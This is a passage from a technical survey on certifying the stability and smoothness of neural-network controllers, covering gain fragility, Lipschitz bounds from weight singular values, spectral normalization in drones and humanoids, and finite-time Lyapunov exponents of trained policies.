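| 4 | over 3 hours | 0.320 s | not available | 22,473 |

With three carts, the shortcut is about 4,000 times faster and loses less than 1% of the volume. That loss is relative to the other certificate, though, and both certified regions may be much smaller than the true one. Both methods use a single Lyapunov function for all the plants in the range, so they also guarantee stability if the springs change at every step, which is unnecessary when the springs are unknown but fixed. Treating the entries as independent makes the results more conservative still. For example, Zhang and Xu also tested a pendulum of uncertain length,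 where the length affects several entries at once, so the range includes combinations that no real pendulum has.

### Fragile gains

Most of the errors so far have been in the plant or the actuator, but the slope change at the start of this section was an error in the policy. A controller designed to tolerate plant or actuator errors may not tolerate errors in the policy itself. *Fragility Analysis of Data-Driven Feedback Gains* (Li, Shakouri and Camlibel, 2025) traces this concern to a 1997 paper by Keel and Bhattacharyya, which showed that gains from H-infinity design and similar methods can be highly sensitive to small changes in the controller. The 2025 paper studies linear gains computed directly from recorded data. Near an equilibrium, the Jacobian of a neural policy acts as the linear gain, and rounding, compression or further training can change it.

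They define the fragility of a gain $K$ by a radius, the largest $r$ such that every change to $K$ with a spectral norm below $r$ leaves the loop stable. One of their examples is small enough to check by hand:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The policy has two slopes, so each gain is a point in a plane, and the stabilising gains fill a triangle. A gain's radius is its distance to the nearest side. For $K=(-1,-1)$ the radius is 0.447, whereas the method of Li and colleagues, which again relies on a single quadratic Lyapunov function, certifies 0.333. The best gain the method finds has a certified radius of 0.667, which is reasonably close to 0.764, the radius of the largest circle that fits in the triangle.

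The certified radius drops sharply when the plant is known only from noisy data. From four noisy steps of the same system, the best certified radius is 0.087. The gain that attains it tolerates changes of up to 0.218 on the true plant, as the triangle shows. The certified radius is smaller because it must hold for every plant that could have produced the data. In a simulation of a fighter aircraft with six state coordinates, the best certified radius was 2.976 without noise, the same as with a perfect model, and on average it fell towards zero as the noise increased.

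Li and colleagues also identify when a gain has no tolerance at all. If the recorded states and actions don't vary enough to limit the possible plants to a bounded set, then for any gain $K$ that stabilises all of those plants, an arbitrarily small change to $K$ destabilises some of them. This is because the data allow any multiple of some pair of matrices $(A_0,B_0)$ to be added to the plant. A gain can stabilise all the possible plants only if $A_0+B_0K=0$ exactly, because any remainder, however small, could be multiplied without limit.

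Suppose the expert in imitation learning always follows the same linear law, without noise or exploration. Its actions are then a fixed function of the states, so the effect of an action can't be separated from the effect of the state. Such data can prove stability only for the expert's own gain, with a radius of zero. A learner that copies this gain almost perfectly may well succeed, but the data can't guarantee it. Varying the actions during data collection removes the problem.

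An earlier paper puts a probability on such failures. Anguluri, Al Makdah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of Data-Driven Controllers for Linear Systems*, add random noise to some of the training data and ask how likely the resulting controller is to be unstable. Using a first-order approximation of how the gain depends on the data, they derive the bound

$$P(\text{unstable})\ \le\ 2n\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(1-\rho)^2}{2\,\bar v\,\kappa^2}\right),$$

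where $\rho$ is the spectral radius of the original loop, $n$ is the number of state coordinates and $\bar v$ measures the variance of the resulting change in $J$. The number $\kappa$ represents non-normality, so loops with nearly parallel eigenvectors get a worse bound.

The paper defines $\kappa$ as the condition number of $J$, but the theorem behind the bound needs the condition number of the eigenvector matrix. The theorem guarantees stability for changes of norm below $(1-\rho)/\kappa$. In the running example, the correct $\kappa$ is 40, which gives a bound of 0.0025. This is safe but four times too cautious. Using the condition number of $J$, 7.4, would raise the bound to 0.0134, and a change of 0.01, which we know is destabilising, would count as harmless.

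Anguluri and colleagues corrupted 50 of 2,000 recorded values from a simulated vehicle and estimated the probability of instability from 10,000 trials. The upper bound was informative only for noise levels between about 0.0001 and 0.0015. More usefully, the gain became less sensitive to any single recorded value as the data set grew, so a fixed number of corrupted values did less harm.

### Are the certificates too cautious?

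The main objection to these methods is that they are too conservative and the systems they certify are too small. The solver can fail even when the loop is stable, because a sector admits many functions besides the real activation, and the proof treats each unit as if it could take any value in its sector regardless of the others. The solver also considers only quadratic Lyapunov functions. None of the certified neural controllers here has more than 64 hidden units or a plant with more than eight state coordinates, so these systems are much smaller than the simulated humanoids in earlier sections.

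The slope constraint of Yin and colleagues makes the proof less conservative, but it adds a coordinate to the Lyapunov function for every hidden unit. For the car, with four state coordinates and 64 units, $P$ grows from 10 unknown entries to at least 2,346. With 512 units, it would have more than 133,000. The shortcut of Zhang and Xu removes the exponential growth in the number of corners, but its matrices still grow with the number of units.

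Li and colleagues respond to the criticism that the lower bound is too cautious by arguing that the exact radius is hard to compute in general, so a bound that a solver can find is more practical. The bound is also safe to use, because underestimating the radius only makes the engineer more careful. For a large network, the distance to instability of the linearised loop still takes little computation, since it needs only $J$ and a sweep over frequencies. It is a local test, but it would have revealed the problem in the running example immediately.

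## How do the singular values of the weights limit a network's sensitivity?

The certificates in the previous section have covered only small networks. A network can also be described by its Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs. For a policy, this constant limits how far the action can move when the state changes by a given amount. The singular values of the weight matrices give an upper bound on it that takes much less computation than a certificate, usually seconds even for a large network.

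### From the weights to a bound

A fully connected network with $L$ hidden layers alternates between multiplying by a weight matrix and applying an activation function $\varphi$ to every entry:

$$f(x)=W_{L+1}\,\varphi\big(W_L\,\varphi(\cdots\varphi(W_1x)\cdots)\big).$$

(Each layer also adds a constant vector, the bias, which does not affect the bound.) By the chain rule, the network's Jacobian at the input $x$ is

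$$K(x)=W_{L+1}D_L(x)W_L\cdots D_1(x)W_1,$$

where $D_l(x)$ is a diagonal matrix that holds the slopes of that layer's activations. A ReLU has slope zero or one, and tanh has a slope between zero and one, so no $D_l$ can lengthen a vector. Since the norm of a product is at most the product of the norms,

$$\|K(x)\|_2\;\le\;\prod_{l=1}^{L+1}\sigma_1(W_l).$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $x$, so the same bound holds at every input. Integrating along the line between two inputs, as in the contraction proof, gives a bound on the Lipschitz constant. Some activations need a correction because their slope can exceed 1. GELU's slope, for example, reaches about 1.13, so each GELU layer multiplies the bound by that factor.

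### Why the product is loose

Take two layers with ReLU units between them:

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Consider a two-layer linear network whose first layer multiplies the first entry of its input by 2 and the second by 0.1, and whose second layer does the reverse. Both weight matrices have a spectral norm of 2, so the product bound on the network's gain is 4. But the network multiplies each entry by 0.2 overall, so its true gain is 0.2, and the bound is 20 times too large. The bound is exact only when the first layer's largest output points in the direction that the second layer stretches most, and here the two directions are perpendicular. The error compounds with depth, so five copies of this pair in sequence have a product bound of 1,024 and a true gain of 0.00032.

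The choice of units matters here, as it does for the closed loop. Suppose we multiply the weight into the first hidden unit by 0.1 and divide the weight out of it by 0.1, then do the same for the second unit with a factor of 2. The network still computes the same function, because scaling a ReLU's input by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor. But $W_1$ is now 0.2 times the identity and $W_2$ is the identity, so the product bound is exactly 0.2.

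### A tighter bound

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard (*LipKernel*, Pauli, Wang and colleagues, 2024), but semidefinite programming gives much tighter bounds than the product. The standard method, LipSDP (Fazlyab and colleagues, 2019), applies the sector idea from the previous section to the difference between two inputs.

For a network with one hidden layer, let $\Delta x$ be the difference between two inputs, and let $\Delta v_i$ and $\Delta w_i$ be the resulting differences before and after activation $i$. A slope between zero and one means that $\Delta w_i(\Delta v_i-\Delta w_i)\ge0$. A solver then looks for the smallest $\rho$ for which some weights $\lambda_i\ge0$ satisfy

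$$\|W_2\Delta w\|^2-\rho^2\|\Delta x\|^2+2\sum_i\lambda_i\,\Delta w_i(\Delta v_i-\Delta w_i)\le0$$

for all $\Delta x$ and $\Delta w$, with $\Delta v=W_1\Delta x$. The real activations make the sum non-negative, so the first two terms together cannot be positive, and $\rho$ bounds the Lipschitz constant. In the diagonal example, the weights 0.01 and 4 prove a bound of 0.2. They do the work of the change of units above, except that the solver finds them automatically.

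Three tiny networks show what the method gains and what it misses.

| Network | Product bound | Semidefinite bound | True Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diagonal example | 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| ReLU($x$) + ReLU($-x$), which equals the absolute value of $x$ | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU($x$) − ReLU($-x$), which equals $x$ | 2 | 2 | 1 |

In the last row, one unit is active only for positive $x$ and the other only for negative $x$, so they can't both have slope one at the same input. The inequality treats the slopes as independent and so gives 2, which would be the Lipschitz constant if both slopes could be one at once.

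However, solving the inequality takes a lot of computation. Its matrix has a row for every input and every hidden unit, so a policy with 49 inputs and two hidden layers of 512 units needs 1,073 rows. Standard solvers factorise such matrices repeatedly, and the computation grows at least as fast as the cube of the number of units. Giving all units in a layer the same weight makes the problem smaller, but it raises the bound from 0.2 to 2.0 in the diagonal example.

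A tighter estimate of a network's Lipschitz constant can decide whether a stability proof is usable. In *Robust Optimal Safe and Stability Guaranteeing Reinforcement Learning Control for Quadcopter*, Gu and Kumar (2024) use a linear controller to stabilise the aircraft and a neural network to add a correction. A matrix inequality gives the largest Lipschitz constant the correction may have without endangering stability over a range of plant parameters. An earlier version of the method estimated the network's constant from the largest row sums of its weight matrices. Using Euclidean norms and an estimate from semidefinite programming instead made the method over 2,400 times less conservative for their quadcopter.

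The room for the correction depends on the linear controller. In the running example, the controller $K=(-0.1,-0.9)$ leaves about ten times as much room as $K=(0,-0.5)$.

### Networks with a built-in limit

Another option is to build the network so that its sensitivity can't exceed a given limit, whatever values training gives its parameters. Pauli and colleagues call this a direct parameterization. Training adjusts unconstrained variables, and a formula converts them into weights that satisfy the semidefinite condition. This means training doesn't have to solve a semidefinite programme or project the weights back into the permitted set.

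Many of these formulas use a version of the Cayley transform. Yoshino, Uchida and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSM*, take any square matrices $\Psi$ and $\Phi$ of the same size and compute

$$Z=\Psi-\Psi^{\mathsf T}+\Phi\Phi^{\mathsf T},\qquad M=(I+Z)^{-1}(I-Z).$$

The spectral norm of $M$ never exceeds one. To see this, write an arbitrary vector as $v=(I+Z)w$, so that $Mv=(I-Z)w$. Then

$$\|v\|^2-\|Mv\|^2=4\,w^{\mathsf T}Zw=4\,\|\Phi^{\mathsf T}w\|^2\ge0,$$

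because the part $\Psi-\Psi^{\mathsf T}$ contributes nothing to $w^{\mathsf T}Zw$.

If every layer's norm were limited to one, the network's sensitivity would be controlled through the loose product bound, and training could use only part of the gain that the overall limit allows. LipKernel and LipSSM therefore make the units between layers trainable. Each layer's input has the same units as the previous layer's output, and only the units of the network's own input and output are fixed. In the diagonal example, the first layer could then have a norm of 2 even though the limit for the whole network was 0.2.

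LipKernel covers convolutional networks, the usual choice for camera images. Pauli and colleagues report that their networks run orders of magnitude faster than earlier designs that build the convolutions in the frequency domain, which matters for a controller that must act many times per second. LipSSM extends the idea to layers with an internal state that carries information from one time step to the next. It limits sensitivity over whole sequences, so a policy built from these layers would have a known gain for the small-gain theorem despite having memory.

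Yoshino and colleagues searched for the inputs and parameters that give the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian. With a limit of 1, the largest norm they found was between 0.996 and 1.000 at every depth from one to eight layers. So the family contains networks that reach the limit, but a trained network may not. In a second test, networks with a limit of 10 learned to imitate a simple system with memory. The system's gain was 1.1, 2.0 or 10, depending on how long its memory lasted, and the largest gains found in the trained LipSSM networks were 1.1, 1.9 and 6.0 respectively.

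In that test, LipSSM had a normalised squared error of 0.0005 to 0.0031, while the best LipKernel networks had errors of 0.13 to 0.43. LipSSM took 100 minutes to train, compared with 10 for LipKernel, and roughly ten times as long to make each prediction. Yoshino and colleagues designed LipSSM for long-term memory, which can explain at most part of the difference in error. LipKernel also did badly on the system with the shortest memory, where inputs more than three steps old hardly matter, and its largest version did worse than its middle one. LipKernel may have been harder to train on this task. The test didn't use either network as a controller.

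### Spectral normalization

Most robotics work uses a simpler method called spectral normalization, which Miyato and colleagues introduced in 2018 to stabilize the training of networks that generate images. For a policy with $L+1$ weight matrices and a desired Lipschitz limit $\gamma$, it works as follows.

1. Store one vector for each weight matrix, random at first.
2. Run one round of power iteration on each matrix, starting from its stored vector, to estimate the spectral norm $\sigma_1(W_l)$. Store the new vector.
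3. Replace each matrix by $\gamma^{1/(L+1)}\,W_l/\sigma_1(W_l)$, so that the norms multiply to $\gamma$.
4. Compute the loss with these matrices, update the underlying weights by gradient descent, and return to step 2.

One round of power iteration is usually enough because the weights change only slightly between updates, so the stored vector is already close to the top singular vector. But power iteration underestimates the spectral norm, so the rescaled matrix's norm ends up slightly above its target. For a proven bound on sensitivity, it is therefore better to compute the norms of the final weights with a full SVD.

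The division scales all singular values of a matrix by the same factor, so it leaves each layer's condition number unchanged. It also enlarges matrices whose norm was below the target. The limit on the whole network is still the product bound, which is loose, so the trained policy's sensitivity may be much lower than $\gamma$.

### A limit inside a stability proof

*Neural Lander* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2018) used spectral normalization on a real drone. Close to the ground, the air from the rotors creates extra lift, which makes a precise landing difficult. A ReLU network with four hidden layers predicted this force from the drone's height, velocity, orientation and motor commands, and a conventional controller subtracted the prediction. The network models a disturbance and is not a policy, but its output feeds back into the control loop at every step.

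Its Lipschitz constant, $L_a$, appears in two conditions. The first concerns a circular calculation: the motor command depends on the predicted force, which depends on the motor command. The controller resolves this by putting its previous command into the network. With the state held fixed, the commands settle to a single answer if

$$\sigma_1(B_0^{-1})\,L_a<1,$$

where $B_0$ is the matrix that converts squared motor speeds into thrust and torque. This is the contraction proof again, applied to the command and not the state. If an extra newton of thrust changed the predicted lift by half a newton, each repetition would halve the remaining error in the command. If it changed the prediction by 1.2 newtons, the commands could swing further apart each time.

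The other condition is $\lambda_{\min}(K_v)>L_a\,\rho$. Here $K_v$ is the controller's feedback gain matrix, $\lambda_{\min}$ denotes the smallest eigenvalue, and $\rho$ limits how much the command changes in one step relative to the tracking error. Under both conditions, the position error shrinks exponentially until it is at most

$$\frac{\epsilon_m}{\lambda_{\min}(\Lambda)\,\big(\lambda_{\min}(K_v)-L_a\,\rho\big)},$$

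where $\epsilon_m$ is the network's largest prediction error and $\Lambda$ is another gain matrix. Lowering $L_a$ makes the denominator larger, but beyond some point a smoother network will also fit the forces less well and increase $\epsilon_m$. Shi and colleagues assume values for $\rho$ and $\epsilon_m$ and do not prove them. For $\epsilon_m$ this is the difficulty that Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues faced, because flight data give the largest error only at the recorded points.

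In ten flights up to one metre and back down, the network reduced the final height error from 0.13 metres to zero and the sideways drift by as much as 90%. When the drone flew an ellipse that passed low over a table and beyond its edge, the height error fell from 0.153 to 0.027 metres. Both comparisons are with the same controller without the network, so they show the benefit of predicting the force, not of normalization.

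The evidence for normalisation itself is weaker. Without it, the network's predictions were irregular at descent speeds outside the training data, and Shi and colleagues saw unexpected controller outputs that led to a crash. They don't report the number of crashes, the value of $\gamma$ they used in flight, or whether the unnormalised network broke either condition.

### A strict limit and a local certificate

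Takase, Yoshikawa and colleagues (2020) applied spectral normalization to policies in *Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning via Spectral Normalization*. Their strict version limits every layer so that the product bound on the policy's gain, multiplied by the plant's gain, stays below one. The small-gain theorem then guarantees stability from every starting state. Their plant, a linear model of a small-scale NASA airliner, had a gain of 30.8, so the policy's gain had to stay below 0.032. They set the spectral norm of each of the policy's three weight matrices to 0.31.

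Their looser version limits only the hidden layers. After training, they look for a local certificate with the method of Yin and colleagues. Limiting the hidden layers keeps the inputs to the activations small. Tanh is nearly linear for small inputs, so narrower sectors suffice and the solver finds a certificate more easily.

| Policy for the airliner | Hidden layer norms | Output layer norm | Product | Performance |
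|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 9.6 and 9.4 | 2.4 | 217 | the reference |
| All layers limited | 0.31 and 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.030 | insufficient |
| Hidden layers limited | 1 and 1 | 24 | 24 | nearly the same as without a limit |

The looser version also gave a larger certified region of starting states than the policy without limits. Its output layer grew to a norm of 24, roughly 800 times the product the strict version allows.

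A better estimate of the Lipschitz constant probably would not have made the strict version work. Even if a solver found the constant exactly, the small-gain theorem would still cap it at 0.032, because the policy has to be weak enough to be harmless even if it pushes the wrong way. The problem for Takase and colleagues' airliner was therefore the small-gain condition, whereas the estimate was a large part of the problem for Gu and Kumar's quadcopter.

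### Too little gain

An upper limit on sensitivity can also make stability impossible. In the running example, suppose that the policy ignores the first coordinate and responds to the second with gain $k$, so that $K=(0,-k)$. The eigenvalues of the loop are 0.9 and $1.3-k$, and it is stable only for

$$0.3<k<2.3.$$

With a Lipschitz limit below 0.3, no policy of this form can stabilise the plant. Feedback from the first coordinate helps a little, but $k$ must still exceed 0.2. This is because the two eigenvalues of a stable loop add up to less than 2, and their sum equals the sum of the diagonal entries of $J$, which is $2.2-k$ regardless of the feedback from the first coordinate. The policy $K=(-0.006,-0.21)$ comes close to this minimum and is just stable.

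The product bound proves that a network cannot stabilise this plant if the spectral norms of its layers multiply to less than 0.2, however long it trains. The bound can't prove that a network will stabilise the plant, because any upper limit on sensitivity also allows a policy that does nothing.

This trade-off appears in networks trained to control Takase and colleagues' other plant, an inverted pendulum. The pendulum is unstable, so their strict version does not apply. Near the upright position, gravity produces a torque of 0.735 newton metres per radian of tilt (mass times gravity times length, using their values), and the policy must produce a larger opposing torque per radian.

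| Limit on each of the two hidden layers | Smallest output norm that could balance the pendulum | Output norm after training | Product of all three norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.94 | 6.84 | 1.71 |
| 1.0 | 0.74 | 1.88 | 1.88 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 1.12 | 2.53 |
| none | – | 1.17 | 16.8 |

With tighter limits on the hidden layers, the output layer's gain grew enough to maintain the gain the whole network needed. If Takase and colleagues had also limited the output layer to 0.5, the network's gain could have been at most 0.125, which is too low for balancing. The tightest limit gave the largest certified region but slowed training.

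### Smooth walking

Humanoid robots are also unstable plants, and the usual reason for limiting their policies' sensitivity is smoothness. Policies trained in simulation often rely on abrupt torque changes that real motors can't follow, which makes the robot shake. One common remedy is the Lipschitz-constrained policy (LCP), which is trained with a gradient penalty similar to the Jacobian penalty of Xie and colleagues. The penalty measures sensitivity directly, so it avoids the looseness of the product bound. But it acts only at states that occur in training, whereas spectral normalization limits sensitivity at every input.

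*Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2025) compares the two on TOCABI, a 1.8-metre, 100-kilogram humanoid robot. The policy had 49 inputs and two hidden layers of 512 ReLU units, and it set the torques of 12 leg joints 250 times per second. Shin and colleagues normalised every layer to a norm of one and then multiplied the output layer by a coefficient, so the sensitivity of the whole network cannot exceed that coefficient.

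Training with spectral normalization used 12.08 gigabytes of graphics memory, about as much as training without any limit. Training with the gradient penalty used 18.98 gigabytes, because it has to differentiate through a gradient. In simulation, the average change of torque from one step to the next was 27.4 without a limit, 9.8 with the gradient penalty and 9.3 with spectral normalization, and all three policies followed the commanded speed about equally well.

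The coefficient needed careful tuning. At 1.0 the torque changes were still 21.3, the best result came at 0.2, and at 0.1 the policy failed to learn. Shin and colleagues attribute the failure to reduced exploration and slower learning. The limit could also have been too low for the policy to keep the robot upright, and their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

In five-second tests on the real robot, the policy without a limit vibrated and failed to walk, while policies with either limit walked without visible vibration. The tracking error in the table is the squared difference between the commanded and actual velocities, and the last column gives the error of a robot that stands still.

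| Command | Torque change, gradient penalty | Torque change, spectral normalization | Tracking error, gradient penalty | Tracking error, spectral normalization | Tracking error, standing still |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward at 0.25 m/s | 16.3 | 7.4 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 0.063 |
| Turn at 0.4 rad/s | 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.006 | 0.015 | 0.160 |
| Forward at 0.1 m/s, turning at 0.2 rad/s | 5.7 | 6.0 | 0.037 | 0.055 | 0.050 |

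Spectral normalization gave a larger tracking error for every command, and for the combined command the error was larger than that of a robot standing still. Part of the error comes from the body swaying with each step, so a large error doesn't mean the robot stayed in place. But the joints also moved more slowly than with the gradient penalty, and a robot that walks more slowly than it should will naturally have smoother torques. The comparison would be fairer at equal walking speed.

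### A limit for each direction

A single limit treats all directions alike, although a robot may need to be soft in one direction and stiff in another. He and Nakamura (2026), in *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, published a method in March 2026 that starts from the stiffness a task allows. On their robot, a Unitree G1, the policy outputs target positions for the joints, and a conventional servo pulls each joint towards its target. If a push displaces the joints, the policy sees this and moves the targets. The stiffness that the push encounters is

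$$K_{\text{eq}}=K_p(I-\alpha J_\pi),$$

where $K_p$ is the servo's stiffness, $J_\pi$ is the part of the policy Jacobian that belongs to the joint positions, and $\alpha=0.25$ scales the policy's output.

For one joint with a servo stiffness of 100, a policy that ignores the push leaves the stiffness at 100. A policy with $J_\pi=2$ moves the target half as far as the joint and reduces the stiffness to 50, while $J_\pi=-2$ raises it to 150. Making the robot softer therefore requires a more sensitive policy with positive $J_\pi$, and lowering the Lipschitz limit only brings the stiffness back to that of the servo. He and Nakamura also tried the ordinary single limit and found that 2.0 was close to the lowest value that kept the robot stable.

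Their own penalty instead applies to the spectral norm of the stiffness, after dividing by a matrix square root $L$ of the permitted stiffness $K_{\max}=LL^{\mathsf T}$:

$$\|L^{-1}K_{\text{eq}}\|_2\le1.$$

As printed, this condition is stricter than He and Nakamura intend. For a single joint, it requires the stiffness to stay below the square root of the limit, so a limit of 100 would allow a stiffness of only 10. The expression $L^{-1}K_{\text{eq}}L^{-\mathsf T}$ would give the intended limit.

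In simulation, under a steady load of 40 newtons, the hand had a stiffness of about 1,000 newtons per metre where the limit was 1,000, and about 400 where it was 200. Lowering the limit made the hand softer, but still twice as stiff as it should have been. One possible reason is that the policy takes the last five time steps as input and a slow displacement changes all five, while the penalty includes the policy's sensitivity to only one. The penalty is also only one term in the training loss, so it doesn't guarantee that the stiffness stays within the limit.

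On the real robot, He and Nakamura dropped a 2.5-kilogram weight tied to the hand. The hand settled in 1.2 seconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for a policy without a Lipschitz penalty. When the robot stepped on a foam pad, its body's root-mean-square rotation rate was 0.247, compared with 0.472 without the penalty. Neither test included a policy with a single limit for all directions, so the results show that limiting stiffness helps, but not that a separate limit for each direction works better.

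### Limiting the motion itself

In *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (September 2026), Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues argued for limiting the motion instead of the Jacobian. Their method, DeCap, limits the torque, velocity and acceleration of the joints and how fast the actions change, with separate limits for the upper and lower body. For example, the arms may accelerate at up to 20 radians per second squared and the legs at up to 600. During training, a simulated run may end early once any quantity reaches 70% of its limit, and the policy then loses all later rewards. The chance of this increases as the quantity rises.

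They compared it with an LCP and with a policy that had penalties for abrupt actions in its reward, on flat ground in simulation.

| Method | Rate of action change, upper and lower body | Joint acceleration, upper and lower body | Speed error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz-constrained policy | 1.76 and 8.75 | 8.42 and 31.96 | 0.28 |
| Penalties in the reward | 1.72 and 5.92 | 7.32 and 16.82 | 0.30 |
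| DeCap | 0.65 and 5.02 | 3.80 and 14.13 | 0.30 |

DeCap was smoothest on all of these measures and followed the commanded speed almost as well. Its smoothness is partly by design, since the measured quantities are the same ones that DeCap limits during training. However, the LCP may have done poorly in the legs because a Lipschitz limit only keeps the change in the action below a multiple of the change in the state. When a foot hits the ground, the state changes very quickly, so the action may change quickly too without breaking the limit.

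DeCap has the opposite weakness. It makes the motion smooth in situations that occur in training but does not limit how strongly the policy would respond to an unfamiliar state, so it supplies no constant for a stability proof. Panchal and colleagues also tested DeCap on a real G1, on carpet, grass, gravel and slopes. It had the lowest body rotation rates on every surface, but those tests did not include the LCP.

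## What do singular values over many steps reveal about chaos?

The limits in the previous section apply to one pass through the policy. A walking robot uses its policy many times per second and never comes to rest at an equilibrium, so its closed-loop Jacobian keeps changing. What happens to a small error over a whole episode depends on the ordered product of these matrices, the multi-step Jacobian:

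$$T_t = J(x(t-1))\cdots J(x(1))\,J(x(0)).$$

Its singular values are the gains over $t$ steps. They tend to grow or shrink exponentially, so it makes sense to take their logarithms and divide by the number of steps. Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026), in *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, do this for networks whose layers act as steps in time, and call the results finite-time Lyapunov exponents:

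$$\lambda_i(t)=\frac1t\,\ln\sigma_i(T_t).$$

The Lyapunov exponents themselves are the limits as $t$ goes to infinity. Oseledets' theorem guarantees that these limits exist for almost every starting state.

In the running example the Jacobian never changes, so $T_t=J^t$.

| Steps | Largest gain | Largest exponent | Largest exponent in units 20 times finer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.31 | +0.84 | −0.081 |
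| 6 | 5.42 | +0.28 | −0.083 |
| 29 | 0.91 | −0.003 | −0.094 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | −0.075 | −0.102 |
| 1,000 | about $10^{-44}$ | −0.102 | −0.105 |
| limit | 0 | −0.105 | −0.105 |

The six-step exponent is positive because of transient growth, while the long-run exponent is $\ln 0.9$, the logarithm of the spectral radius. After 1,000 steps, the transient still makes the exponent 0.003 too high. The last column uses the finer units introduced earlier for the second coordinate. Changing units multiplies the gain by a bounded factor, which shifts the exponent by the logarithm of that factor divided by $t$. This shift goes to zero as $t$ grows, so only finite-time exponents depend on the units.

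Lyapunov exponents also measure error growth correctly in cases where the eigenvalues of single steps do not. The two alternating matrices from an earlier section multiply an error by four every two steps, so their largest exponent is $\tfrac12\ln 4=0.69$.

### Growth inside a bounded region

A chaotic loop has a positive largest exponent, but its trajectories stay in a bounded region. For example, a controller might double the angle of a wheel at every step. The angle always lies between 0 and 360 degrees, but an error of 0.01 degrees grows to about 82 degrees after 13 steps. The exponent is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

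*On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes the Lyapunov time, which is one divided by the largest Lyapunov exponent, as the horizon beyond which predictions become meaningless. The actual horizon also depends on the initial error, but only logarithmically. For the wheel, a sensor that is twice as accurate extends the prediction by only one step.

A positive exponent alone doesn't prove chaos. The do-nothing policy in the running example has a largest exponent of $\ln 1.3=0.26$, but its errors just grow without limit. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also compute the sum of all the exponents, which is the growth rate of volume. They call a loop unstable if the largest exponent and the sum are both positive, and chaotic if the largest exponent is positive but the sum is negative. Under this rule,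 a linear loop with eigenvalues 1.3 and 0.5 counts as chaotic because its sum is negative, even though its errors grow without limit along one direction. For a robot, we therefore also need to know that the motion stays bounded.

### Computing the exponents

Multiplying the Jacobians together and computing the SVD of the product works only for short horizons, because the product's condition number grows exponentially. In double precision, a standard SVD routine makes rounding errors of about $10^{-16}$ times the largest singular value, so it can't accurately compute singular values smaller than that. In the running example, this happens to the second singular value after about 260 steps. Geometrically, all the columns of the product turn towards the fastest-growing direction, until rounding makes their directions indistinguishable.

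The remedy is to straighten the columns at regular intervals. Engelken, Wolf and Abbott (2020), in *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks*, give the procedure for networks with internal feedback, and it carries over to a control loop:

1. Run the loop until it has settled into its usual motion.
2. Choose $m$ random directions, perpendicular to one another and of length one, as the columns of a matrix $Q$. With $m=1$ the method finds only the largest exponent.
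3. Compute the closed-loop Jacobian $J$ at the present state, replace $Q$ by $JQ$, and advance the state by one step.
4. Every $w$ steps, factor $Q=Q'R$, where $Q'$ again has perpendicular columns of length one and $R$ is upper triangular with a positive diagonal. Add $\ln R_{ii}$ to the running total for exponent $i$, and replace $Q$ by $Q'$.
5. After a long run, divide each total by the number of steps.

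The first diagonal entry of $R$ is the factor by which the first column has grown. The product of the first two entries is the factor by which the area spanned by the first two columns has grown, and the same pattern holds for volumes. Averaging the logarithm of the first entry over many steps therefore gives $\lambda_1$, and averaging the logarithm of the product of the first two gives $\lambda_1+\lambda_2$. Continuing this way gives every exponent without forming the long matrix product.

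The first few totals are unreliable because the random columns take time to rotate toward the right directions. If the first column in the running example starts at $(0,1)$, its total includes all the transient growth, an excess of $\ln 20\approx3$. Engelken and colleagues therefore let $Q$ evolve for a while before they start adding to the totals.

They also give a rule for the interval $w$, which should be about $\ln\kappa/(\lambda_1-\lambda_m)$, where $\kappa$ is the largest acceptable condition number. For a robot with exponents from 0.1 to −2 and $\kappa = 10^6$, the interval is about six steps. If the interval is too long, the smallest exponents become inaccurate first.

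### Chaos in trained policies

Young and Pugeault applied a version of this method to simulated robots from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard benchmark. The seven tasks were moving a point mass, balancing a pole on a cart, swinging the pole up before balancing it, making a two-legged walker stand, walk or run, and making a two-legged "cheetah" run. They trained each of three algorithms three times on every task. Soft actor-critic (SAC) and TD3 learn from the robot's experience and use a second network to estimate future reward. Dreamer V3 also learns a model of the plant and trains the policy on trajectories that the model predicts.

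For each state coordinate, they started a copy of the simulation 0.0001 away from the original. They measured how the copies separated over 1,000 steps instead of using Jacobians, and made the differences perpendicular again every ten steps. They repeated this from 20 starting states.

On the walker and cheetah tasks, the largest exponent was positive for all three algorithms and the sum of the exponents was negative. On the three simpler tasks, SAC and TD3 had negative exponents, but Dreamer's were slightly positive. When the controller took no action, the largest exponent was zero on every task.

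In one demonstration, changing the torso angle of a walking robot by 0.0005 degrees led to clearly different motions after about 50 steps, and the total reward varied considerably. Dreamer's walking policy had a Lyapunov exponent of 0.161, so an error of 0.0001 would grow to 1 in about 57 steps of a 1,000-step episode. A sensor a thousand times more accurate would delay this by only about 43 steps.

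To reduce the exponent, they added a penalty to Dreamer's training. Dreamer's model generates three random futures from one starting state, and the penalty is the variance between them, summed over the imagined steps. The variance covers both the predicted states and the model's internal memory.

| Task | Exponent, standard | Exponent, with penalty | Reward, standard | Reward, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
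| Point mass | 0.033 | −0.028 | 870 | 881 |
| Pole, balance | 0.025 | 0.023 | 979 | 971 |
| Pole, swing up | 0.015 | 0.024 | 781 | 866 |
| Walker, stand | 0.169 | 0.065 | 973 | 962 |
| Walker, walk | 0.161 | 0.141 | 949 | 951 |
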